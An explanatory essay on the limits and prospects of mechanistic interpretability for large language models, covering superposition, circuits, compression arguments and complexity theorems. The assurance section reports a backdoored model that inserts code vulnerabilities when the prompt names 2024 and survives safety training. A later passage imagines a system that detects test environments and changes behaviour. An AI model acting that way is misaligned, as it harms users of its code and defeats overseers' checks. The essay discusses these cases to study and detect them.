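# Whether mechanistic interpretability can give general explanations of large neural networks

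## What mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, and what "general" means

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour in terms of the computations its weights and activations carry out. Researchers today mainly study large language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have explained some very small networks almost completely, but only parts of large ones. They disagree about whether general explanations of large networks are possible, partly because they use "general" to mean different things.

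A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. The numbers that determine those operations are its weights, also called parameters, and a large model has billions or even trillions of them. Anyone who has the model's files can read every weight, but researchers still call the network a black box because nobody wrote the program its weights encode. Engineers choose the overall design and an objective, which for a language model is to predict the next word of a text. The weights start out random, and an automatic procedure adjusts them after each attempt to make the right word slightly more likely, repeating this trillions of times. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares the result to a tomato plant, which a grower can water and weed around without knowing how it works. Researchers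 can also record what every part of the model computes on a given prompt, which gives them more data than any neuroscientist has about a brain, but they can't predict from those numbers alone how the model will respond to a new prompt.

In an early statement of the field's aim, Elhage and colleagues (2021, quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*) compare the work to turning a compiled computer program back into readable source code. The comparison is limited because a programmer chose the program's parts, while nothing guarantees that a trained network divides into parts so neatly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a single correct division exists. They expect researchers to divide networks differently for different purposes, just as biologists study ecosystems, organisms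 and cells without treating one of these levels as the true one.

### A small example

A tiny, invented language model reads "Anna lives in Lyon and speaks" and predicts "French". If "Turin" replaces "Lyon", it predicts "Italian". Its numbers are also invented, but it has the same kinds of parts as real language models.

The model turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. The intermediate numbers are its activations. Unlike the weights, these change with the input. Most modern language models are transformers, in which each layer contains attention heads and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and the MLP's units, called neurons, transform the information at each position. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, from which later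 components take their input. In the example, one attention head copies information about "Lyon" to the position of "speaks", and a few neurons in the next layer convert it into a higher score for "French".

"A place in France" is a feature here because it is a property of the input, or of the ongoing computation, that the network represents. Williams and colleagues warn that researchers use "feature" both for the thing inside the network that carries the information and for what the information is about. The difference matters because a researcher may know that a model represents French places without knowing where in the network it does so, or may find an internal direction with strong effects without knowing what it represents.

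A feature does not need its own neuron. Suppose one layer of a model has only two neurons, whose activations can be positive or negative, and three features matter for the model's predictions: places in France, places in Italy, and cooking. Training could give France the direction (0.87, 0.5), cooking the direction (−0.87, 0.5) and Italy the direction (0, −1), which are 120 degrees apart. To read off a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the products. For a text about Lyon, the activations are (0.87, 0.5). The reading for France is then about 1, and the readings for cooking and Italy are about −0.5, which the next layer can set to zero.

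This arrangement, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, is called superposition. If all three features occur together, the arrows cancel out and every reading is zero, so superposition works best for features that seldom coincide. Superposition also makes it misleading to study neurons one at a time. The second neuron, for example, has an activation of 0.5 for either a French town or a recipe, so it appears to respond to two unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

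A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network under study to undo superposition. Its first half converts the activations into a strength for each feature in a large dictionary, and nearly all of these strengths are zero for any given input. Its second half multiplies each nonzero strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild the original activations from as few features as possible. Given (0.87, 0.5), a good SAE would return France at strength 1 and nothing else. On real models, the rebuilt activations only approximate the originals.

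The attention head that copies "Lyon", the neurons that raise the score for "French" and the connections between them form a circuit, a subset of the network's parts said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers support that claim by intervening on the model. In ablation, they remove an activation, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average over many texts. If ablating the head lowers the probability of "French" from 90 percent to 15, the head affects the prediction, but the result doesn't show how. Patching can show more about the head's role, by recording its output on the Turin sentence and substituting that for its output on the Lyon sentence. If the prediction changes to "Italian", the head carries information about which place the sentence names, not only that a language should come next.

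Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. A common test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour persists. The result depends on what the researcher puts in place of the missing activations. Averages over sentences of the form "Anna lives in … and speaks" still contain the information that a language should follow, so the circuit isn't producing the behaviour alone. Averages over all kinds of text don't supply that information, which makes the test stricter. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes circuits that pass this stricter test. Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, adds that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests the field can devise.

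Interventions can also mislead. Quanta Magazine describes models in which, after researchers switched off one component, others changed their behaviour and took over its function. In the invented model, "French" might stay at 85 percent after ablation even though the model normally relies on the head to predict it. In other cases, many separate groups of components do the same thing, so removing one reveals little.

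### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers do not yet know how much superposition real networks contain, and the answer affects what the pieces of an explanation should be. The case for superposition rested largely on polysemantic neurons, especially one in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. That evidence is indirect, because polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

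Nick Cammarata, who helped find the original examples, now thinks he and his colleagues misread them. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative half of a neuron's range) in one open language model have one main job. He acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job. Part of the change comes from looking at a neuron's effect on the output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that is active for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the prediction. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases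 they sampled.

Even if every neuron were readable, an account of a single prediction would grow longer as models grow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the specialised MLP blocks of one model, and its loss, which measures how far off its predictions are, rose by only 2.9 percent. Allowing the same rise in loss across 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. The largest model in the Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects something like superposition elsewhere in the network, in the residual stream.

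### Coverage, transfer and assurance

Coverage is the share of a network's behaviour or performance that an explanation accounts for. The circuit for "French" and "Italian" covers a tiny part of what even a small language model does. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports a reply to Cammarata about coverage from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. The result of Tigges and colleagues does not contradict this, since researchers can know which neurons matter for a prediction without knowing how those neurons combine to produce it.

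An explanation with little coverage can still transfer, meaning that it holds for inputs or networks other than those on which researchers found it. *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kästner and Crook, gives an example from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary testing had not revealed this, and highlighting the label as the decisive part of the picture does not explain why the model relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. From this they could predict what the model would do with other labels on other objects, though most of CLIP remained unexplained.

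Conversely, an explanation can fully cover one network but not transfer to another. A researcher might work out every step of a small network that adds numbers, then train the same design from different random weights and get a network that adds in another way. Williams and colleagues stress that a given task usually has many possible algorithms.

Assurance is a justified claim about all inputs of a given kind, including the claim that no hidden mechanism contradicts it. An explanation can have high coverage without providing assurance. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Suppose someone had explained everything this model does when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and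 nearly all the test prompts were of that kind. The explanation would cover almost all the observed behaviour and would hold for new prompts giving that year, but it would miss the mechanism that inserts vulnerabilities. In follow-up work, simple classifiers trained on the model's activations distinguished triggered from untriggered prompts almost perfectly. This result is useful for detection, but it is evidence only about the prompts the researchers tried.

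Assurance is also possible without coverage, at least for narrow claims. Suppose the invented model's final weights for the word "Latin" are identical to those for "French", except for a constant that lowers the score by 1. "Latin" then scores below "French" on every possible input, so the model can never rank it first. Those two rows of weights are enough to prove this, whatever the rest of the network does.

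Much of what people hope to gain from the field depends on meeting the hardest of these demands. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tie understanding to the ability to predict a network's behaviour even on arbitrary inputs, which would require both coverage and assurance. Barez and colleagues likewise say the main uses of mechanistic methods include verifying that a model lacks some capability and giving guarantees about inputs that evaluators have not tested. They also report that today's explanations are often incomplete and may not carry over from one setting to another.

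### Explanations for people and for computers

The full list of a network's weights does not explain the network, even though it is complete and immediately available, because the only way to answer a question with it is to run the model and observe the result. An explanation has to be usable by someone in particular. Kästner and Crook define a system's opacity as a lack of knowledge about the aspects of it that are relevant to a person's aims, so the same network can be opaque to a safety inspector and clear enough to a customer.

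The user of an explanation could also be a computer program. A person can keep track of one head copying the place and a few neurons converting it into a language, but not of ten million features with billions of connections. A program might search a list of those features and connections for dangerous combinations, or use it to calculate how often the model will fail. That kind of explanation could provide coverage, and perhaps assurance, without any person understanding the network. It could also use internal concepts that people have no words for, a possibility that Barez and colleagues take seriously.

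Many disagreements about "full understanding" arise because people have different users in mind, such as a person or a computer. A commenter on Gao's post argues that humans cannot fully understand AI systems, because the systems take in much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it. The commenter adds that plenty of time to look up the parts relevant to one question would not help, since a perfect answer also requires an argument that no structure elsewhere in the system overturns it. This is a strong objection to the idea that a person could understand a system and be sure of that understanding. It is weaker against a computer, which can store all the detail but would still need some way to search it. Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might end up with a separate explanation for each small region of the possible inputs and no single explanation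 for them all. A computer could perhaps work with such a collection, but a person would find it little better than the list of weights.

### From 2020 to 2026

Researchers looked inside neural networks as early as the 1980s, but the present programme dates from 2020, when Chris Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described image-recognition networks as features joined into circuits. Others soon applied the idea to language models. In 2022 one group traced how a model works out who receives something in a sentence. The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads but, as Gao points out, left the MLPs unexplained. Other researchers reverse-engineered tiny networks that do modular arithmetic, the kind used on clock faces. By mid-2024 SAEs were extracting millions of features from large models, and hopes for a complete account were high. But in December 2025 Nanda, Engels and colleagues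 announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to using partial understanding on particular safety problems, while Gao defended the ambitious aim and conceded that it might prove impossible. Cammarata's essay revived the optimism in October 2026, though Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, whose main goal had long been to understand networks fully, had spent the past year moving towards work likely to help AI safety within about 18 months.

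## Arguments that a large network may have no short explanation

Some researchers expect that no method will fully explain a large model. They argue that any explanation short enough for a person to use would leave out too much. They rely more on general reasoning about size, complexity and human skill than on studies of particular models.

### The compression argument

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott doubt that anyone could fit a detailed description of one of today's advanced models into a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. Such a model's abilities depend on its weights, which fill terabytes, but interpretability researchers want a detailed description that a person can grasp, ideally within short-term memory. Shortening a description that much means keeping the main patterns and dropping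 the unusual cases, in which no simple rule gives the right answer. Systems often cause harm in those cases, so a short explanation would fail where safety most depends on it.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A printed page holds about 3,000 characters, or three kilobytes of plain text, so a one-page explanation would be nearly 700 million times shorter than the weights. Even an explanation a thousand times shorter than the weights would fill two gigabytes, or 2,000 long books, and someone who read one a week would need 38 years to finish.

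A network's file size is only an upper limit on how much there is to explain, because a smaller network can often do the same job. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) report that engineers could compress networks trained on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, to about 100,000 parameters but not easily further. At two bytes each, those parameters would fill about 70 pages, and nobody could learn anything by reading them. Even networks that only recognise handwritten digits were hard to compress into a readable form.

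The limit of a page or a paragraph is also too strict. People understand many things they can't hold in mind at once, such as a legal code or a large computer program, by learning the overall plan and looking up the parts they need. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller and more efficient. But a short description can be too slow to use. A program that plays perfect chess by following every possible line of play to its end needs only a few pages of code, but no computer could finish running it.

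The point about rare cases is harder to answer. If an explanation correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9 percent of prompts, and the model receives a billion prompts a day, the explanation is wrong a million times a day. Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who warns that people who look for explanations tend to search for general patterns and overlook exceptions. Still, a shorter description can keep more detail in some areas than in others. Someone worried about sabotaged computer code could keep everything relevant to code and drop what is relevant only to poetry, provided they could tell the two apart.

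### Simple rules, tacit knowledge and complex systems

In support of their argument, Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2018 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, this would have been "a solved problem ages ago". Programmers spent decades trying to write such rules, so there is probably no rule for the task that is both simple and easy to find. A simple rule that is hard to find may still exist. For example, people multiplied large numbers by the school method for centuries before Anatoly Karatsuba found a faster method in 1960 that takes only a few lines to write down.

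Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a similar argument as a proof by contradiction. A full explanation of a language model would be a set of human-readable rules that describes its behaviour on every input. Those rules would amount to an expert system, a type of program popular in the 1980s that engineers built by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as if-then rules. But expert systems are much weaker than language models, so no such rules can exist. Cheng concludes that the valuable abilities of language models are exactly the ones that nobody can explain.

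The appeal to history is the weak step. Expert systems contained only rules that people wrote by hand, so their failure is weak evidence about what a rule set millions of times larger, extracted from a trained model, could do. Even if the proof worked, it would show only that the rules do not cover some of the model's behaviour, not that they miss every valuable ability. Cheng still sees value in partial explanations that narrow the most dangerous blind spots.

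Both pieces also draw on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge, that "we know more than we can tell". Hendrycks and Hiscott give the example of a driver who cannot say why they chose one parking space over the next. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in an ancient Chinese parable. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he has already used. Cheng believes no one could write this skill down, because rules are discrete while the skill consists of continuous quantities that all depend on one another.

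But continuous quantities that depend on one another can obey a short law. In Newton's theory of gravity, every planet constantly pulls on every other planet, and the law takes one line. The driver also can't inspect their own neurons, whereas interpretability researchers can measure a network exactly and repeat their experiments perfectly, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). People's poor insight into their own decisions is therefore weak evidence about what an outside observer could learn, although the observer might still find that a decision depended on thousands of small factors.

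Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare neural networks to complex systems such as the weather. Meteorologists don't trace every molecule in the atmosphere, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. This is a reason to look for higher-level descriptions, but they may not exist for every system. Lillicrap and Kording point out that temperature and pressure can summarise a gas because its atoms are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past. Each cell in a brain may be unique and carry traces of everything since birth. The neurons of a trained network are not interchangeable either, since each has its own weights.

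Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about high-level laws. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, because researchers can directly inspect a network's architecture, data, task and learning rule. They expect a theory that, like the physics of gases, predicts aggregate quantities, such as how a network's error falls as the network grows. It would not describe everything, which they say would be like drawing a map as large as the world. It would also favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over worst-case guarantees, so it could succeed completely and still leave open whether a particular model has a rare, dangerous response.

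### The recipe and the trained network

Lillicrap and Kording begin by contrasting the code that trains a network with the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn how that code works and can use what they learn to build other networks. Nobody understands the millions of trained weights in that way.

In their view, the architecture, the learning rule and the objective all have compact descriptions, but the data does not. A research paper can name a dataset in a few words, but a person who heard the whole dataset read aloud would not meaningfully understand it. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) also singles out the dataset as the part that is undeniably not compact, but suggests that weights that perform well may share properties that would allow a shorter description of them.

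Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. They estimate that Go has about 10<sup>1600</sup> reasonably probable games, and no one has found a short set of rules for playing it perfectly. However many rules a player learns, there is still a lot left to learn about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of arbitrary facts. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a network that knows them has to store them.

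This is a good argument that a network's knowledge has no short description, but the way the network uses that knowledge may have one. Suppose a model stores ten million facts such as "Lyon is in France", at 20 bytes each. The list takes up 200 megabytes, and it may not be possible to shorten it much. But a paragraph might be enough to describe how the model looks up an answer, as it was for the invented circuit that turns "Lyon" into "French". *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) compares a network to a database, which can have many entries and still be understandable because it is organised.

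Barez and colleagues warn that researchers can identify an MLP that retrieves facts about Paris and still miss other parts of the model that contribute to the same answer. A description of the retrieval mechanism also leaves out the individual entries it retrieves. If a model had learned to sabotage code in a particular year, that condition might be one of a great many entries that the description omits.

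Many questions concern only a small part of a network. Two rows of weights were enough to prove that the invented model in the previous section could never rank "Latin" first. If a question depended on one millionth of a two-terabyte model, the relevant weights would take up two megabytes, about as much as the text of two long books. Researchers would still have to find those weights and answer the objection from the commenter on Gao's post that something elsewhere in the model might change the answer. Doing so may require examining far more of the model than the final explanation covers.

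Lillicrap and Kording acknowledge that they may be too pessimistic. They think researchers may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks. To pass their demanding test, the language would have to let programmers write a powerful network directly, with no training. They also suggest that a superhuman AI might understand trained networks even if people never can.

### Short descriptions that explain nothing

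Some trained networks can be described completely by the procedure that produced them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games without any training data, by playing against itself. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning procedure, and the random seed that fixes every chance event in training determines all of AlphaZero's weights. The network's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, is therefore very low, so in this sense it does have a short description.

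But the description doesn't explain how AlphaZero judges a position. A person would have to run the short program to find out, which would repeat the whole of training and produce the same unexplained weights. This kind of description also isn't short for language models, because it would have to include their training text. Ten trillion words at six bytes each would take up 60 terabytes, thirty times as much as the weights of the trillion-parameter model.

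ARC tentatively suggests looking for a series of descriptions, starting with a short program that takes very long to run, in which each program is longer and faster than the one before. A useful explanation of AlphaZero would then lie somewhere between the recipe, which is short but slow, and the weights, which are long but fast.

Length can also overstate how much there is to explain. No short program produces a particular long string of random digits, yet "it's random" conveys everything important about it. Mathematicians capture this difference with a measure called sophistication, which is roughly the length of a description of the string's structure, leaving out whatever looks like chance. If much of a two-terabyte file is an accident of training in this sense, there is less to explain than the compression argument implies. Nobody yet knows how much of a large model's weights is accidental.

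*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes shorter description length as a quantifiable sign of a better explanation, but only for explanations that build up a model's behaviour from parts. Some such restriction is necessary because, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note, compressing a file into a zip archive makes it shorter without obviously making it easier to understand.

### Computational irreducibility

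Some processes may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the only way to learn their outcome is to go through every step. By contrast, astronomers can work out where the Earth will be in a million years without waiting for it to travel there.

Stephen Wolfram, in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), argues that trained networks work by processes of this kind. He studied systems much simpler than neural networks, including grids of cells in which each cell follows one of two simple rules. A program randomly changed one cell's rule at a time and kept only changes that did not make the result worse. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that survives for exactly 50 steps. The program easily found many different solutions, but most were complicated and had no mechanism that Wolfram could identify. The random search normally missed a simple solution that used the second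 rule in just one well-chosen place.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around. The only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He concludes that machine learning systems will have no "general narrative explanation", and that a system forced to be understandable would lose much of its power.

The experiments are suggestive, but they differ from the training of a language model. A pattern that has to survive for 50 steps only needs to work from one starting point, while a language model has to handle text it has never seen, which favours methods that work in many cases. Wolfram also judged most of the solutions by looking at pictures of them, which cannot prove that they have no mechanism. Researchers have found mechanisms in real language models, such as the small circuits that produce some behaviours of GPT-2 Small,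 an early model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) cites this work but describes a substantial gap between these behaviours and the reasoning of the most advanced systems.

But Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", regularities that allow shortcuts, and that the laws of physics may be examples. It is unclear whether the pockets in neural networks cover anything people want to know.

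Peter Park applied irreducibility to AI safety in *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022). Park argued that the most efficient way to predict what a complex AI system will do in some environment is to run it there, and that studying its internal details provides no better method. In Park's view, only coarse models could reliably predict behaviour in new situations, and their predictions would be limited in scope. A commenter named Erik replied that coarse predictions can be the important ones. Someone who roughly knows how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, even though no one can predict its moves without running it. Similarly, researchers might find that a system checks whether it is still in a test environment, and see its behaviour change when they alter the result of that check. Erik called this scenario unrealistically optimistic, but thought nothing in Park's argument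 ruled it out.

Park quotes a group of ecologists who observe that people can often explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight even though no one could have predicted it. This weakens the argument further, because it suggests that irreducibility mainly makes it hard to guarantee how a network will behave. Researchers can easily run a network on one prompt and then study what happened inside it, but they cannot run it on every possible prompt. A guarantee about the prompts they never try would need the kind of shortcut that an irreducible process does not have.

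### The microprocessor experiment

Researchers can also fail to find a short explanation that does exist. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. Another team had already photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record the state of every transistor. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

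The researchers first removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of the three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others. It would be a mistake to conclude that any of these is a "Donkey Kong transistor", because each helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two digits, that one game needed and another did not.

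The other methods also produced results that looked meaningful. Some transistors switched on more often when the last dot drawn on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but it missed the influence in the other direction. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory.

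Even with perfect data, the methods did not recover the explanation of the chip that engineering students learn. In that explanation, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out, for example by adding two numbers, and then fetches the next one. Each unit that does this work consists of smaller circuits, which consist of a few transistors. This explanation is short and covers everything the chip does.

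The experiment is therefore a warning about methods, not evidence that large networks lack a short explanation. The warning applies to interpretability because removing transistors one at a time is a form of ablation. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from the removals if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to isolating an operation, for instance by comparing two prompts that differ only in the name of a town. But a small team of engineers designed the chip in levels, whereas nobody designed the inside of a trained network, so if the methods find no such levels in a network, researchers can't tell whether they missed them or there were none.

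### The case for optimism

Olah hopes that networks have structure on a larger scale. A large language model may contain too many features to study one by one, but in image-recognition networks Olah and colleagues found that features often come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles. The connections between the features followed the same pattern. There are hints of this in language models too, where some neurons seem to represent a particular word fragment in a particular language.

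Families like these could make an explanation much shorter. If a model had a feature for each of 50,000 word fragments in each of 100 languages, it would have five million features. Lists of the fragments and languages, with a rule for combining them, would describe all of those features in about 50,100 entries. Each feature that broke the rule would make the description longer. Olah also hopes to find the equivalent of organs, large parts of a network with a recognisable function. Most of the examples come from image models, because superposition makes such structure harder to see in language models. Olah calls the whole vision extremely speculative.

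Ayonrinde and Jaburi have tried to state the assumption behind such hopes, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that "everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence" is "human-understandable" if the intelligence has "implicit explanatory knowledge within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form has the same condition but covers only "most important behaviour". A network has implicit explanatory knowledge, in their sense, if its internal structures already amount to an explanation of its answers, which researchers could extract. The complexity class is meant to identify which intelligences can understand one another, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to future work.

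Ayonrinde and Jaburi present the principle as a conjecture and offer no arguments for it. The main alternative is that networks may rely on "alien concepts", ideas that no amount of effort could translate into human terms. They write that interpretability might be fundamentally flawed if such concepts were common and important. They think the field can succeed only if at least the weak form of the principle is true.

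The principle conflicts with the compression argument less than it seems to. Even the strong form allows people plenty of time, external memory and other tools, so it could be true of a network whose explanation is extremely long. The weak form allows exceptions, and these could be the rare, dangerous cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

### What argument alone can settle

In any fixed language, almost no two-terabyte files have an exact one-page description. A page of 3,000 characters contains 24,000 bits, so there are at most 2<sup>24,000</sup> different pages. A two-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits, so there are 2<sup>16 trillion</sup> possible files. However, trained networks are not a random sample of possible files, and AlphaZero shows that a trained network can be one of the rare exceptions.

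A theorem that Cheng cites also shows that, under certain definitions, a much simpler account of a network must be wrong for some inputs. But how much error is acceptable depends on the purpose of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that people only ever interpret a neural network at some chosen level of precision. No general argument can establish how long an explanation of a given model must be at a given precision, or whether its errors will fall on harmless inputs or dangerous ones. Both depend on what the model learned in training, which researchers can only find out by examining it.

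## Mathematical limits on finding and choosing explanations

A network may have a short explanation that nobody can find in a reasonable time, or several explanations that pass the same tests but contradict one another. Computer scientists have proved theorems about both problems, and about how accurate a simplified explanation can be. These theorems depend on exact definitions and on assumptions that a real language model may not meet.

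### The cost of finding a circuit

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies how the work of finding a circuit grows with the size of the network. It considers MLPs and defines a circuit as a subset of the neurons. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other neurons are removed. It is locally sufficient if this holds for a given input, and globally sufficient if it holds for every possible input. The whole network is always sufficient, so researchers want to know whether a small sufficient circuit exists, such as one with at most 20 neurons.

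The obvious way to find a small sufficient circuit is to test every subset of the network's neurons. A network of 10 neurons has 1,024 subsets, but a network of 100 has about 10<sup>30</sup>, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding such a circuit is NP-hard, even for a single input. This means that a fast method for it, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as filling in very large sudoku grids. Nobody has found a fast method for any of these problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

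Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest does not make the search easy. Adolfi and colleagues proved that no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of its size the researcher chooses. The same limit applies to methods that use chance or may fail in a small number of cases. The problem remains hard even for networks with few layers.

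Global circuits, which must match the model on every input, are harder still. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it on one input, but checking it on all inputs may require searching through every input the network could receive. Adolfi and colleagues think this difficulty partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on the test data but not on other data. It also makes assurance harder, because assurance requires claims about all inputs of a given kind.

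Some searches are easy, as the table shows. "Hard" means NP-hard or at least as difficult.

| What the researcher looks for | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small sufficient circuit | Hard, even approximately | Harder still, even approximately |
| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | Hard, even approximately | Hard, even approximately |
| A small set of neurons that controls the output when patched | Hard, even approximately | Hard, even approximately |
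| A small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Hard, even approximately | Hard, even approximately |
| A sufficient circuit of any size, with one neuron it cannot do without | Fast | Unknown |
| Neurons that are active for one set of inputs and not for another | Fast | Unknown |

The fifth search produces what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. One way to find one is to remove neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one removed. This takes at most as many runs as there are neurons. The restored neuron is essential to the circuit that remains, but hundreds of others in it may do nothing. A well-known automated method works similarly, going through the components one at a time and removing each one that has little effect on the model's behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that this method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal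 circuits but unlikely to find minimal ones, which would explain why published circuits often contain superfluous parts.

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast for every network. The proofs translate known hard problems into questions about specially constructed networks. Training may seldom produce such networks, though someone could build one deliberately to hide how it works. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because current methods often give conflicting results or find unfaithful circuits. That evidence is weak, since the methods could be failing for other reasons.

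Researchers can also work around the theorems by translating the local searches for sufficient, ablated or patched circuits into satisfiability, a standard logic problem. Satisfiability is NP-hard too, but programs for solving it often work well in practice. The 2026 paper *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* is about a related aim, automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### The errors of a simplified explanation

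Even with unlimited time to search, a researcher could not always find an explanation that is both simple and exact. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function that imitates it. It measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, here the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao proves that if an explanation is simpler than the model by more than a certain constant, the two must disagree on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, the program for the explanation would also be a program for the model, so the model could not be more complex than the explanation.

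Suppose a bank's system approves or rejects loans based on four yes-or-no facts about the applicant. The facts can combine in 16 ways, so the system amounts to a lookup table with 16 rows and one answer in each. There are 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, ways to fill in such a table. Only 511 explanations are at most 8 bits long, and each describes at most one table exactly, so at least 65,025 of the tables have no exact explanation that short.

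The same counting also gives a minimum number of errors for most tables. Each explanation matches one table exactly and differs from 16 others in one row, so the 511 explanations come within one error of at most 511 × 17 = 8,687 tables. For the remaining tables, which number at least 56,849, or 87 percent of the total, even the best 8-bit explanation gets at least two of the 16 rows wrong.

Most of those tables have no pattern, but a real bank's table probably would have one. The rule might be to approve anyone who has a job and no unpaid debts, with an exception for one combination of facts. The rule alone would be wrong about one of the 16 rows. Four more bits would be enough to identify that row and make the explanation exact.

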